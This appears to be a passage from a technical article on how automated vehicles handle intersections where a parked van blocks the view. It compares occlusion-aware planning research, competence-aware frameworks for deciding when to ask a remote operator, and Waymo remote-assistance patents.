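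A remote operator could not have prevented the collision. Braking from 17 to 6 mph takes about 0.6 seconds at 8 m/s². At the median delay Waymo reports for its US centers, a signal's round trip to an operator alone takes half that time, and the operator then needs several seconds to give a considered answer. At 17 mph, the car travels about 23 m in three seconds. A Waymo agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the curb.

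Asking for approval makes sense only where the vehicle can safely stand still until the answer comes, as it can at the stop line behind the van. A vehicle already driving past a queue cannot wait for an answer, so a hidden child's safety depends on the speed the ADS chose before the child appeared.

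## How a vehicle can edge forward without asking

At the corner with the van, the car can see far enough only once its nose is 45 cm inside the crossing lane, in the path of traffic it may not have detected yet. Planners that edge forward on their own make a short, slow advance when the information it would provide about whether to go is worth the added exposure to traffic. Roboticists call this active perception.

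A car can also see more by moving sideways. *Occlusion-aware speed and road position planning for autonomous vehicles*, Narksri's 2022 doctoral thesis at Nagoya University, describes a planner that shifts the car within its lane to see around an obstruction. In simulation, it usually discovered hidden vehicles earlier than a planner that ignored visibility. This would help little at the van corner. Moving half a meter sideways, away from the van, adds 2.5 m of view at the lane's edge, but the nose would still have to enter the lane by about 41 cm instead of 45 cm.

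### Adding up the risk

One early method keeps a running estimate of the danger of pulling out and updates it as the car moves. McGill, Rosman and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Risk Metrics for Navigating Occluded Intersections*, built it at the Toyota Research Institute and MIT. The software cuts every lane the car must cross or join into short segments and adds up

r = Σ P(Cᵢ) · P(Eᵢ | Cᵢ)

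Here P(Cᵢ) is the probability that a car occupies segment i, and P(Eᵢ | Cᵢ) is the probability that that car would be involved in an incident if the automated car went now. Incidents include near misses and cut-offs as well as collisions.

The occupancy probability starts from the average rate of traffic. It drops for segments the sensors observe to be empty and stays up for segments they cannot see. The incident probability is 0 for a car too far away to arrive in time and 1 for a car too close to stop comfortably. Between those distances it falls exponentially, at a rate that represents the other driver's attentiveness.

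If r is below a threshold, the car goes. Otherwise, once it is within a set distance D of the intersection, it slows in proportion to the distance d that remains:

v′ = v · d / D

The car therefore spends most of its time where the view is best, and stops at the intersection's edge if the risk never falls far enough.

McGill and colleagues set the risk threshold in their experiments at 0.02, which accepts one incident in fifty crossings, so that the car would not wait forever. For the van corner, assume that every hidden car counts as an incident and every visible stretch is empty. With 30 cars an hour at 50 km/h, the risk at the stop line is about 0.022, so the car creeps forward about a meter and goes. With 300 cars an hour, the risk is still about 0.14 at the lane's edge, and the car stays there. The method therefore ends the deadlock only where traffic is light.

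McGill and colleagues tested the risk method on one-tenth-scale cars, which turned left across a loop of six others. Virtual obstructions hid the traffic, and a motion-tracking system supplied the positions of the cars that counted as visible. They compared the method with a simple rule under which the car goes whenever there is a large enough visible gap. With traffic at 0.75 m/s, the risk method completed 90% of turns without contact and the gap rule 70%. At 0.5 m/s, the risk method fell to 70%, while the gap rule led to a collision in every run when other cars were near. Tripling the required gap raised the gap rule's success rate to 80%.

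The risk method succeeded in 77% of 30 runs and the gap rule in 75% of 20, though the gap rule's total seems to leave out the batch in which it kept crashing. The risk method also took longer, averaging 5.9 seconds against 3.8. With so few runs, the clearest finding is that both methods depended heavily on tuning for the speed of the traffic. MIT CSAIL's summary, *Better autonomous “reasoning” at tricky intersections*, adds that lingering in the middle of the intersection raised the risk of a collision, so the software sets a minimum speed once the car has entered.

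### A game against a hidden driver

Reachable sets, the areas a hidden car could occupy at each future moment, grow quickly. If the hidden car could be moving at 15 m/s, a three-second plan has to avoid a 45 m stretch of road, because it assumes the automated car will see nothing new in that time. Zhang and Fisac dropped this assumption in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021). Their planner still prepares for the worst case, but it accounts for the automated car's ability to respond once a hidden car comes into view.

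They model the encounter as a chase. A hidden pursuer, who always knows where the automated car is, tries to hit it. While the pursuer is out of sight, the automated car has to commit to a path blindly. Once the pursuer appears, both sides can react to each other. Two sets decide who wins:

- The hidden set contains every state the pursuer could be in at a given moment without having come into view.
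- The danger zone contains every state from which the pursuer could force a collision even after the automated car has seen it.

If the two sets never overlap along the planned path, the automated car can always escape in time. This condition is less strict than staying clear of every place the pursuer might go, because the pursuer can take only one of its possible paths.

Zhang and Fisac tried the planner in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, at a T-junction where parked trucks hid part of the oncoming lane. In one run, a hidden car appeared when the automated car could still have stopped, and the planner calculated that the automated car could clear the junction safely at full acceleration. In another, the hidden car appeared earlier, so the automated car stopped, waited for it to pass, crept in and then drove on. The comparison planner, which avoided the whole reachable set, always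 froze before the junction.

Zhang and Fisac's game-based method would probably still fail at the van corner. They do not count a stop inside an intersection as safe, so a car at the lane's edge must either stay there or cross completely. At their maximum acceleration of 4 m/s², the crossing car needs two seconds to clear the lane, but a car approaching from just beyond the visible 20 m arrives in 1.4 seconds. Counting on future views helps when the car can see farther before it has to commit to crossing, but at this corner it sees farther just after that point.

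The planner also reasons strategically about only one hidden road user at a time and falls back on full reachable sets for any others.

### Learned and belief-based planners

Software can also learn to creep by trial and error. Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network in a traffic simulator to choose repeatedly between waiting, moving forward slowly and going. The task was a left turn across two lanes, with obstructions 30, 60 or 90 m long and a limit of 60 seconds. Other cars could not brake, so any mistake was likely to end in a collision.

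With 60 m obstructions, the network completed 93% of turns in an average of 16 seconds and crashed in the other 7%. A network limited to waiting or going crashed in 37% of runs, which is good evidence that creeping itself matters. The third method was a hand-written rule that crept forward and went only when every visible car was far enough away in time. It never crashed, but it took 29 seconds on average and ran out of time in 17% of runs.

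The training rewards help to explain the crashes. A car lost 10 points for a collision and 0.01 points for every 0.2 seconds, so a car that timed out lost 3. On that scale, the published results give the network that crashed one time in fourteen a better score than the rule that never crashed. Isele and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to design a reward that produces no collisions.

Belief-based planners calculate what to do instead of learning it by trial. They keep a probability for each place a hidden car could be, update it with every observation, and choose the action that does best on average across many simulated futures. Engineers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (Trentin, Medina-Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviews such planners and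 concludes that they avoid excessive caution but cannot guarantee safety. Nyberg and colleagues add that sampling-based methods handle rare events poorly, which matters here because a car behind the van on a quiet street is a rare event.

Trentin and colleagues' own method also lowers its estimate of how fast hidden traffic is moving if nothing has emerged from behind an obstruction after a second or two, because anything still there must be moving slowly. This works only where the sensors can see both ends of the hidden stretch, which they cannot do at the van corner.

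### Drivers who can see the nose

All of these methods make the automated car mostly or entirely responsible for avoiding a collision. Narksri's solution to the deadlock gives part of that responsibility to the hidden driver, who may be able to see the car before it can see them. The thesis assumes that a driver could notice the car from anywhere with a clear line of sight to its front bumper. This area is larger than the area the roof sensor covers because the sensor sits behind the bumper.

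Once the car's nose is just past the van's corner, still about 1.2 m short of the lane, an approaching driver could in principle see it from any distance. The roof sensor, 2 m farther back, covers only about 10 m of the lane at that moment. This sensor position makes it hard to drive the car out of the side street, but it also means approaching drivers could see the nose before the sensor covers much of the lane.

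The planner stops the vehicle at the line and checks whether it can cross before any possible hidden car arrives. If it cannot, it waits until hidden drivers could have seen the bumper for 1.2 seconds, an assumed reaction time. It then assumes they will slow down and move over slightly, and advances up to 6 m past the stop line to get a better view.

Narksri tested this with recordings from two walled-in intersections in a residential part of Nagoya. A driving instructor crossed each one eight times in a car with a laser scanner on its roof. A simulator then fed the planner the recorded scan nearest to the simulated car's calculated position, so the test combined real views with simulated movement. The planner crossed both intersections at speeds similar to the instructor's when it used the assumption about hidden drivers. Without that assumption, the simulated car stopped and did not move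 again.

The method relies on other drivers to yield, but the simulation treated everything in the recorded scenes as stationary. The test therefore shows that assuming they will yield ends the deadlock and produces human-like driving, but not how often that assumption is wrong.

A later version, described in *Deadlock-Free Planner for Occluded Intersections Using Estimated Visibility of Hidden Vehicles* (Narksri, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2021), bases the assumed behavior on recordings of driving instructors, drivers aged 65 or over and typical drivers. According to the thesis, 18 people made 232 crossings of blind intersections, and their speeds fell into three patterns. The planner crossed a simulated intersection of two narrow roads, where a comparison planner stopped indefinitely. However, the recordings show how people approach a blind corner, and people may behave differently when a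 bumper suddenly appears in their lane.

### Planners from 2025 and 2026

Recent planners mostly refine these ideas and run fast enough to replan many times a second. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that computes two paths at once, one that explores and one that falls back to safety. Both begin with the same half second of movement, so the car can commit to it before knowing which path it will need.

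In a simulated intersection with ten other vehicles and buildings at the corners, Zheng and colleagues' planner got a car through in 12.5 seconds without a collision. The car never went below 1.6 m/s. Two existing planners also avoided collisions, but they took 16.4 and 17.9 seconds and slowed the car to a stop or nearly so. A version of Zheng and colleagues' planner that ignored hidden traffic crashed. They then ran the planner on a robot about 38 cm long, at a model intersection with three other robots. The robot slowed from 0.5 to about 0.3 m/s at the blind corner and then accelerated through. An external tracking system supplied the robots' positions, so the experiment tested planning but not sensing.

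Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, set a limit on the probability of a collision. Their software runs repeated simulations to estimate, for each position and speed, how likely the car is to stay safe over the next ten seconds. When that probability falls below a target, the software permits only accelerations that will bring it back up. In the tests, all run in the CARLA simulator, pedestrians stepped out from behind a parked truck at an intersection. The table gives the results for cars that started 120 m away at 6 m/s, with 50 runs for each method.

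| Method | Runs without a collision | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, with a 95% target | 98% | 23.5 s |
| Brakes whenever there is any hidden risk | 98% | 31.4 s |
| Always stops at the intersection first | 96% | 28.8 s |
| Plans around reachable sets | 90% | 29.2 s |
| Neural network trained to drive from sensor data | 70% | 19.1 s |

The new method was as safe as the most cautious one and eight seconds faster. But a 98% safety rate over 50 runs means that the car hit a pedestrian once. No operator could accept a target of 95% on a real street, and 50 runs are far too few to check a target that an operator could accept. The planner based on reachable sets is supposed to be safe in the worst case, but it still had collisions, and Wang and colleagues attribute some of them to an inaccurate model of how the simulated car moved. A mathematical guarantee of safety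 holds only if the vehicle and its surroundings behave as the equations describe.

Nyberg and colleagues (2026) built a planner that combines optimistic plans with a verified fallback. Its guarantee covers only hidden traffic that obeys the rules, and they tested it only in simulation.

None of the studies above reports an automated, full-size car edging into live traffic. The closest evidence comes from the small cars used by McGill and Zheng and the real laser scans from Nagoya. Robotaxi companies presumably have more capable software for corners with blocked views, since their cars drive on city streets every day, but these studies do not show how well it works.

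### Where the assumptions can fail

Zheng and colleagues assume that hidden vehicles travel no faster than 10 m/s (36 km/h). At the van corner, a planner using that limit would treat 32 m of visible road as enough. A driver doing 50 km/h would cover that distance in 2.3 seconds, almost a second before the automated car was clear.

The hidden road users in these tests were cars or, for Wang and colleagues, pedestrians walking at a steady 1 m/s. None were cyclists. Zheng and colleagues assume that hidden vehicles keep to their lanes, and say their method would have trouble in less orderly places, such as among pedestrians. Cyclists pass between lanes and parked cars, so a planner that places phantoms only in the middle of lanes would put them in the wrong place.

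The protruding nose is itself a hazard, and the risk depends on who is coming. At the van corner, the bumper has to stop about 1.3 m from the lane's centerline. A car 1.8 m wide driving down the middle of the lane would miss it by 40 cm, and a truck 2.5 m wide would miss it by about 5 cm, not counting its mirrors. A cyclist riding half a meter from the edge of the lane would have to swerve toward traffic or hit the bumper. None of the studies separately measures the harm caused by the nose, including crashes between other road users who swerve around the car.

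Most of these planners do not let the car reverse. McGill and colleagues assume that it cannot move backward, and Isele and colleagues let it choose only to wait, creep or go. With these planners, a car that has edged out and then detects a truck can only stay there or go.

### What a person could add

McGill and colleagues also had an expert drive the small car by remote control, using only its three camera feeds. The expert chose the speed while the computer steered. The expert completed 90% of 20 turns without contact, taking 10 seconds on average, while the software alone completed 77% of 30 turns, taking 5.9 seconds. The difference in success is too small to mean much with so few runs, but the expert was clearly slower and, according to McGill and colleagues, often missed openings that the software judged safe.

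Combining the expert with the risk software worked only under some conditions. When the expert chose the speed and the software could override it, every turn in that set of trials succeeded. When the expert also had to steer, software help with only the speed lowered the success rate from 80% to 70%.

A remote operator cannot see past the van either, but may be better able than the software to judge how likely hidden traffic is, and whether it would brake, on a particular street at a particular hour. The operator could also tell the car not to cross there at all, but to turn right and go around the block. These planners cannot do that, because they take the route as given and choose only how and when to drive it.

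## How a vehicle can decide when to ask a person

A remote operator may judge a blocked corner better than the ADS does, but every request occupies the operator and keeps the car stopped. Under the simplest policy, the ADS handles the situations its designers foresaw and calls a person for the rest. It learns nothing from the answers, so it would send a hundredth request about the same corner even if operators had approved the first ninety-nine.

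Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Alliance Innovation Lab, a Silicon Valley laboratory with staff from Nissan, developed an alternative called a competence-aware system. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that learns from people's past responses how much human involvement each maneuver needs.

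### Four levels of human involvement

For every situation, the planner chooses an action and one of four levels of autonomy, which are unrelated to SAE International's Levels 0 to 5. The person may sit in the car or in an operations center.

| Level | What happens | Probability that the next situation is s′ |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | A person drives | τ(s′) |
| Verified | The car proposes an action and waits for approval | λ(approval) · T(s′) + λ(disapproval) · [s′ = s] |
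| Supervised | The car acts while a person watches and can take over | λ(no response) · T(s′) + λ(override) · τ(s′) |
| Unsupervised | The car acts alone | T(s′) |

The current situation is s, and the next one is s′. T(s′) is the probability that the car reaches s′ by carrying out the action itself, and τ(s′) is the probability that it gets there with a person driving. λ is the probability of each response, which the planner estimates from experience. The bracket equals 1 if the situation has not changed and 0 if it has. A car that asks for approval therefore either gets it and acts, or stays where it is.

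The planner adds up penalties for the action itself, the chosen level of human involvement (for example, the wait for a free operator) and the effort required of the person. It then picks the plan with the lowest expected total for the whole trip.

An autonomy profile, κ, restricts the choice by listing the levels of autonomy the car may use for each action in each situation. Some limits are permanent, such as a law against driving unsupervised in a school zone, and others are provisional. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), a longer account of the framework, gives an example that fits the corner with the van. A car may at first need approval for anything it does without a clear view, and later learn to edge forward unsupervised because the person accepts that much risk.

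The car cannot loosen these limits by itself. If it estimates that a neighboring level would work better, it must ask a person to add that level to the profile before trying it. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration. The car may also ask to move down a level to collect responses it would otherwise never get.

### Approval before the lane, override inside it

The 2020 driving experiment involved passing an obstacle rather than crossing an intersection. The obstacle blocks the car's lane, so the car must enter the oncoming lane without knowing whether anyone is coming. It can safely wait before entering that lane, so a person approves the move first. Once in the lane, it can't safely stop for an answer, so the person watches and overrides if necessary. In 10 simulated trials, Basich and colleagues found that the car used the best level of autonomy in about 90% of situations after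 fewer than 60 human responses.

At the van corner, the same switch belongs at the edge of the crossing lane. The car can wait as long as necessary before that edge. Past it, if the road carries 300 cars an hour, between one and two cars will arrive on average during a 20-second wait while the car's nose is in their lane. A car that needs one approval to creep forward and another to go would therefore wait for the second in the path of traffic. Before it crosses the edge, the car should settle who will decide the rest of the maneuver.

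An override is also less useful when the person is remote. When the automated vehicle's nose reaches the lane, another vehicle that comes into view may be only 1.4 seconds away, and signals to and from one of Waymo's US centers would typically take 0.3 seconds of that. That leaves about a second to notice the vehicle, decide and act, and braking would still leave the nose in the lane.

In the 2022 version of the experiment, Basich and colleagues dropped the approval level. They reasoned that decisions in this maneuver are made second by second, so asking for approval before each one could be impractical or even dangerous. The simulated car needed slightly more than 100 responses to reach the best level in every situation it could meet, partly because the condition for moving up a level was stricter.

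Neither figure is evidence that edging is safe. In the 2022 simulation, edging always reveals the oncoming traffic, and only the "go" action can cause a crash. Apart from random errors, the simulated person never objects to edging while the view is blocked, so the best level for edging is unsupervised. The simulation does not penalize the vehicle for having its nose in another vehicle's lane.

### What a request costs

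Suppose a request takes 20 seconds, including the wait for a free operator, and the operator approves 80% of requests. After a refusal the car stays put and asks again. The average time A then satisfies A = 20 + 0.2 · A, so

A = 20 / 0.8 = 25 seconds.

This assumes that the car can ask again after a refusal. In a patent application for the framework, a refusal instead hands control to a person, who may need about 60 seconds to take over. If a request takes 20 seconds and 20% of requests are refused, the average time is 20 + 0.2 · 60 = 32 seconds.

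To compare delay with danger, both need the same unit. Let K be the delay, in seconds, that a company would accept to prevent one collision, and p the probability that the move ends in a collision if the car makes it without asking. Acting alone then costs p · K. If the operator never approves a dangerous move, asking pays when

p > 25 / K.

If K is a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days of delay for one car, the threshold is one collision in 40,000 moves. The choice of K is a value judgment, and the 40,000 figure changes in proportion to it.

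Operators also make mistakes. Let q be the share of all requests they approve, here 0.8, and m the share of dangerous moves they approve. If traffic is different each time the car asks, the probability that an approved move ends in a collision is p · m / q. Asking pays when p · K is greater than 20 / q + (p · m / q) · K, which simplifies to

p > 20 / (K · (q − m)).

| Dangerous moves the operator approves (m) | Collision risk above which asking pays |
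|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 40,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 35,000 |
| 40% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 70% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 80% | never |

In the last row, the operator approves dangerous moves as often as any others, so the answer contains no information and the car has waited 25 seconds without any benefit. This could happen at the van corner, because the operator can't tell whether another car is coming behind the van without a source other than the automated car's own cameras, such as a traffic camera or another vehicle in the fleet. Even without such a source, a good operator can still improve the decision, for example by recognizing that the van is about to leave.

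The formula can also help identify which moves to ask about. On a road with 30 cars an hour, a car that pulls out blind from the stop line meets hidden traffic about one time in fifty. If one in a hundred of those encounters ended in a collision, the risk would be one in 5,000, and asking would be worthwhile with any operator who caught more than 30% of the dangerous cases. Edging forward exposes only the car's nose, and if it were a tenth as risky, at one in 50,000, asking would not be worthwhile even with a perfect operator. A company that assigned ten times the cost to a collision would ask before both moves. The one-in-a-hundred and one-tenth figures are assumptions, and real values would have to come from fleet data.

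Frequent requests also lengthen the wait for each answer. If each request took 20 seconds, the 70 or so assistants that Waymo had on duty in February 2026 could have answered at most 12,600 an hour, or about four per vehicle, and queues would have built up well before requests reached that rate. Cities have enough blocked corners that requests at every one would use up much of this capacity.

The 2020 framework leaves out the benefit of asking that this calculation includes. In its transition rule, an approved move has the same outcome probabilities, T, as an unsupervised one, which amounts to setting m equal to q. The 2022 version has the person supervise after approving, which adds a chance to intervene. In both, the car asks mainly because its profile does not allow it to act unsupervised and because acting under supervision might end in an override, which carries a penalty. In the 2022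 simulations, if the car could predict the person's responses perfectly, approval and supervision were never the best level, and the car would either go alone or hand over control. This makes sense because a car that can predict the answer does not need to ask. Asking for approval permanently is worthwhile only where the operator knows something that the car cannot know.

### Competence as the operator sees it

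Basich and colleagues define competence as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, given how the person responds, so it depends on both the vehicle and the person. If a car can pass a parked truck well but its supervisor takes over every time, its competence for that maneuver is low, and the best plan may be to let the person drive. The same car with a more trusting supervisor would have higher competence without any change to its software.

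One advantage is that the car can respect limits without detecting the reasons for them. An operator may know that a street is icy when the sensors cannot detect the ice, and the operator's refusals will teach the car to be careful there. Basich and colleagues also avoid choosing an arbitrary performance score above which a car counts as competent.

However, an overconfident operator teaches the car to be overconfident. Basich and colleagues prove that a car will never use a level of autonomy its operator would forbid if it starts at levels the operator accepts and always asks before trying a new one. The guarantee covers only what the operator would permit, so the car may still be hit if the operator wrongly believes that edging past vans is harmless.

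A car needs much less feedback to learn what a person will say than to learn whether a move is safe. In the simulations, the car was allowed to act unsupervised once the estimated chance of an override fell below 15% for ordinary navigation, or 5% for passing an obstacle. Sixty approvals in a row for one move at one corner would show, with 95% confidence, only that the operator objects less than about 5% of the time. Establishing a risk below one in 40,000 would take about 120,000 approvals in a row from an operator who never missed a danger.

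The proofs also rest on two assumptions about the person:

- Consistency means that the person nearly always gives the same response in the same situation.
- Stationarity means that this pattern of responses does not change over time.

Real operators probably become more permissive as they get used to a system, or stricter after an accident. Basich and colleagues simulated an operator who changed over time, starting out 60% consistent and improving with every trip. The car learned about as fast as with a person who was 90% or 100% consistent from the start. It needed roughly twice as many responses from a person who stayed at 80%.

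A consistent person who saw the same situation each time would approve nearly always or nearly never. With the 80% approval rate in the cost example, the operator is probably noticing something that the car's description of the situation leaves out, so the car is treating different situations as the same. In that case, asking again 20 seconds after a refusal may get the same answer.

*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes how a robot can use a person's responses to find information missing from its model. In simulation, a delivery robot crossed roads on a campus and at first considered only the traffic at each crosswalk. The simulated person also considered whether the crosswalk was at a blind corner, so the robot could not predict the approvals from traffic alone. When the robot had at least 30 responses for a situation and still could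 not predict the next one, it searched its unused sensor data for a feature that improved its predictions and added that feature to its model.

On varied routes, this brought the robot to the best level in nearly all situations, while a robot with a fixed model improved by only a few percent. On a single repeated route, the learning robot crossed only one crosswalk and did not learn that visibility mattered. A taxi fleet would encounter many more corners, but it could learn the effect of visibility only if its software already recorded how far each car could see.

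### Blocked intersections and a real car

The patent application mentioned above, *Introspective Competence Modeling for AV Decision Making* (Basich, Wray and colleagues, 2021), applies the framework to an intersection. Nissan, Renault and the university filed it in 2019, and the US patent office has since granted the patent. In its example, a car is at a stop line and another vehicle blocks its left-hand sensors. The car can stop, go or edge forward. It chooses to edge forward at the level that requires approval, so it sends the proposed action to a remote operator. If the operator approves, the car edges forward. Otherwise, a person takes control.

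The application also distinguishes approval from supervision. A car that needs approval should stand still until a person gives it, whereas a supervised car can keep moving and relies on the person to intervene. The application proposes strict initial limits around pedestrians, in poor visibility and at large, busy intersections, and looser ones on highways. The car works out a separate level for each relevant road user, so it would assess a pedestrian at the same corner independently of the parked vehicle. The application reports no tests of the intersection example.

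The 2022 article includes simulated intersections on a map of streets around Amherst. At each one, the car had data on whether something blocked its view, whether pedestrians were present and how many other vehicles there were. The simulated person refused to let it go straight or turn left with a blocked view if a pedestrian or more than one other vehicle was also present. On one fixed route, the car's average cost fell after fewer than 40 responses.

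It also changed its routes, and after 100 trips it tended to avoid areas with many pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads, including the town center. For the car behind the van, driving around the block may be better than asking a person.

These intersections were very simplified, however. Every turn the car attempted succeeded, so a collision was impossible, and the car could not edge forward. The experiment shows that software can learn a person's rules about blocked views and plan around them, but it does not test whether those rules prevent crashes. The framework also assumes that the car knows its situation fully. Basich and colleagues say that it does not yet extend to situations the car can only estimate, because it would be unclear which possible situation a person's response referred to. A car hidden behind a van creates this kind of uncertainty. A "view blocked" flag records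 that something may be hidden, but not how likely that is.

The evidence from a real vehicle is limited. The 2022 article includes a preliminary analysis of two safety drivers in a prototype, who could override it by braking or accelerating. The team correlated 11 features of the driving situation with three kinds of override for each driver, which gave 66 correlations. Only two were stronger than 0.4, both for the same driver. The strongest was −0.55, compared with −0.17 for the other driver. So the two drivers intervened for different reasons, and the 11 features explained little of what either did. Both drivers sat in the car, and a remote operator with only a video feed might respond differently.

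### Busy operators and newer proposals

A fleet has many operators, and they are not always free. In *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023) criticize the earlier framework for assuming a single, perfectly consistent person, and add each operator's state to the car's model. In their simulated delivery service, a local operator has a reliable connection but may be busy with another vehicle. A more distant operator is always available but less consistent, especially over a poor connection.

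The new planner's average costs were 1% to 19% lower than the old planner's on all eight test routes. The old planner also sent about twice as many requests, because it could not distinguish refusals caused by the situation from those caused by the operator. Mahmud and colleagues assume that the car always has exact information about each operator's state. An operations center could fairly easily report who is busy, but not who is tired.

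Other researchers base the decision on the machine's own abilities instead of people's responses. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning Via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022), robots learn to predict their failures from what they perceive and plan paths that avoid them. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) proposes measures of "machine self-confidence", which combine a system's knowledge of the world and of itself with its ability to reason and carry out a task. As part of this self-assessment at a blocked corner, the ADS can easily calculate how many meters of the lane it can see, but it is harder to estimate whether a person would do better.

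Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 cover what happens once a vehicle needs help. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) describes a center that automatically rates each request by urgency and vehicle type, queues it and assigns it to the next suitable operator. With this queue, the 20 seconds in the cost example would vary from minute to minute, and a car that knew the queue's length could ask more selectively at busy times. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) describes a system that either suggests the kind of help or leaves the choice to the operator. If neither the system nor the operator finds a workable maneuver, the vehicle stays stopped.

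*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts, leaves open whether an operator who is already watching should request control or the vehicle should switch modes by itself and wait for commands. It also describes a smooth change between automated driving and teleoperation, without first bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, as still unexplored. An override inside the crossing lane needs that kind of change, so the supervised level in the 2020 experiment depends on a handover that nobody had worked out for remote operators.

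*When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites an industry guideline that defines remote assistance as guidance for a vehicle that enters a minimal risk condition, its stable stopped state. Under that definition, a vehicle that decides to ask for help is also deciding to stop. SAE International's definition more broadly covers any event that the ADS cannot manage, but Brettin and colleagues object that such a situation may already involve unreasonable risk. For a car at a corner with a blocked view, both points favor sending the request while the car is still behind the line, before it edges forward to where waiting is dangerous.

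## How a request to edge forward is sent and answered

Waymo has patented an exchange that suits a car still waiting behind the line. It applied in the US in August 2020 and received US patent 11,726,471 in August 2023. The European Patent Office also lists related applications in Europe and China, and a second US application published in November 2023.

### One click, one short move

The exchange has four steps:

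1. The vehicle stops where something blocks at least part of its sensors' view, and sends a request for assistance that includes this fact.
2. The operator's screen displays the vehicle's current state and an option that lets the vehicle move forward gradually by a predefined distance.
3. The operator selects the option, and the computer sends the instruction.
4. The vehicle moves forward by that distance and monitors its surroundings for changes as it goes.

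The operator does not steer or choose how far the car goes. Because the distance is predefined, a hasty operator cannot send the car all the way across the intersection with one click. The monitoring in the fourth step protects the car from hazards that appear after the click, provided that the car stops without waiting for another instruction.

Two other Waymo filings differ on when a vehicle should send a request. In *Remote assistance for autonomous vehicles in predetermined situations* (Fairfield, Furman and Herbach, 2019), the vehicle requests help in situations its designers have listed in advance, so they would have to include blocked views. *Remote Assistance for an Autonomous Vehicle in Low Confidence Situations*, on the patent-tracking site Prosecution Insights, reproduces the claims of an application Waymo filed in September 2024. In one version, the software detects that something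 partly blocks the view, works out two options and sends a request if its confidence in them is below a threshold.

The two options can be to stay put or to pass the obstacle. The request includes sensor data showing the obstruction, and it can also include questions for the operator and timestamps that would show how old the images are. The operator can choose an option, propose a different one, set a range of speeds or tell the car to be more cautious. Edging forward, the step between waiting and going in the 2020 design, is not one of the two options in the claims.

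In February 2026 a US patent examiner rejected all 20 claims of this application. One reason was that "partially obstructed" had no clear meaning, so the examiner read it as any obstruction from 0% to 100%. Another was that a 2009 publication on controlling vehicle convoys already described the method. Waymo responded in May. The vague wording would also be a problem on the road, because a vehicle that sent a request for any obstruction, however small, would send one at nearly every city corner.

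### Why a limited step is safer than permission to go

Suppose the predefined distance is half a meter. At the van corner, each click would change the view as follows.

| Clicks so far | Visible stretch of lane | Time a car at 50 km/h takes to cover it | Front bumper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 m | 0.6 s | 2.25 m short of the lane |
| 1 | 9 m | 0.6 s | 1.75 m short |
| 2 | 10 m | 0.7 s | 1.25 m short |
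| 3 | 12 m | 0.9 s | 0.75 m short |
| 4 | 16 m | 1.2 s | 0.25 m short |
| 5 | 28 m | 2.0 s | 0.25 m inside |
| 6 | the van no longer limits it | – | 0.75 m inside |

If the operator instead approved the entire crossing at the line, they would be relying on a view of 8 m. With steps, the operator makes each decision with a better view than the last. A mistake in any of the first four steps cannot put the car in front of cross traffic, because the car does not enter the lane. It could still hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind the van, so the monitoring matters during those steps too.

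The car can also stop in a much shorter distance when it edges forward. At 0.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², it stops within 18 cm. A car that pulls out from the line at 2 m/s² reaches the lane's edge after 1.5 seconds, at 3 m/s. If it detects another vehicle at that moment, it stops 1.8 m inside the lane, just past its middle and in the other vehicle's way.

An approval also goes out of date quickly. If an operator takes two seconds to look at the screen and click, a crossing car at 50 km/h travels 28 m, more than three times the length of road visible from the line. An operator who sees an empty lane therefore cannot be sure it will still be empty when the automated vehicle moves. To approve a short step, the operator only has to judge that the next half meter is clear and worth taking.

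A fixed distance has drawbacks, though. If each request takes 20 seconds, as in the earlier cost example, six clicks take two minutes. After the fifth click, the car waits with its nose in the lane and its view still 16 m too short.

It would work better to define each step forward by where it ends than by its length. One approval could cover the 2.25 m to the lane's edge, the last place where the car can safely wait. A second approval could cover the remaining 45 cm and leave the ADS to decide whether to cross. At half a meter per second, the car would cover those 45 cm in about one second.

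An operator who clicks the same button six times to approve harmless-looking moves may let the car enter the road without ever considering whether it should. If the second request explicitly asks for permission to enter the lane, the operator has to consider that question.

### Checkpoints, waypoints and recommended paths

Twelve days after the first application, Waymo filed a related one for vehicles that need a route more than a better view. *Methods and Systems for using Remote Assistance to Maneuver an Autonomous Vehicle* (Sucan, Herbach and Winter, 2022) starts from a similar deadlock, such as in a crowded parking lot or near a crash or roadworks. The US patent office granted the patent in December 2022, according to *Collin Winter*, Trea's list of that inventor's patents.

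The vehicle's request lists possible ways to reach a second location. At least one includes a maneuver the vehicle needs approval for, such as a U-turn or reversing. For each option, the screen can show a path, a difficulty score and a warning if the vehicle would temporarily reduce its safety buffer. The operator can adjust an option or draw a new one.

At the van corner, a U-turn would let the car leave and take another route. Approval to reverse, given before the car edges out, would let it back away from an approaching truck. Most of the planners described earlier do not allow the car to back away.

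Sucan and colleagues also divide each path into segments separated by checkpoints. The vehicle reports its progress at each checkpoint and continues unless the operator, who can watch it, tells it to stop. In the short-step design, by contrast, the vehicle moves a set distance per approval. If the connection failed, a vehicle that needed another approval would stay where it was, while one that only reported its progress would continue unless its software treated the lost connection as a reason to stop. At a blocked corner, staying put is safer than continuing until the vehicle crosses the lane's edge, after which it is more dangerous.

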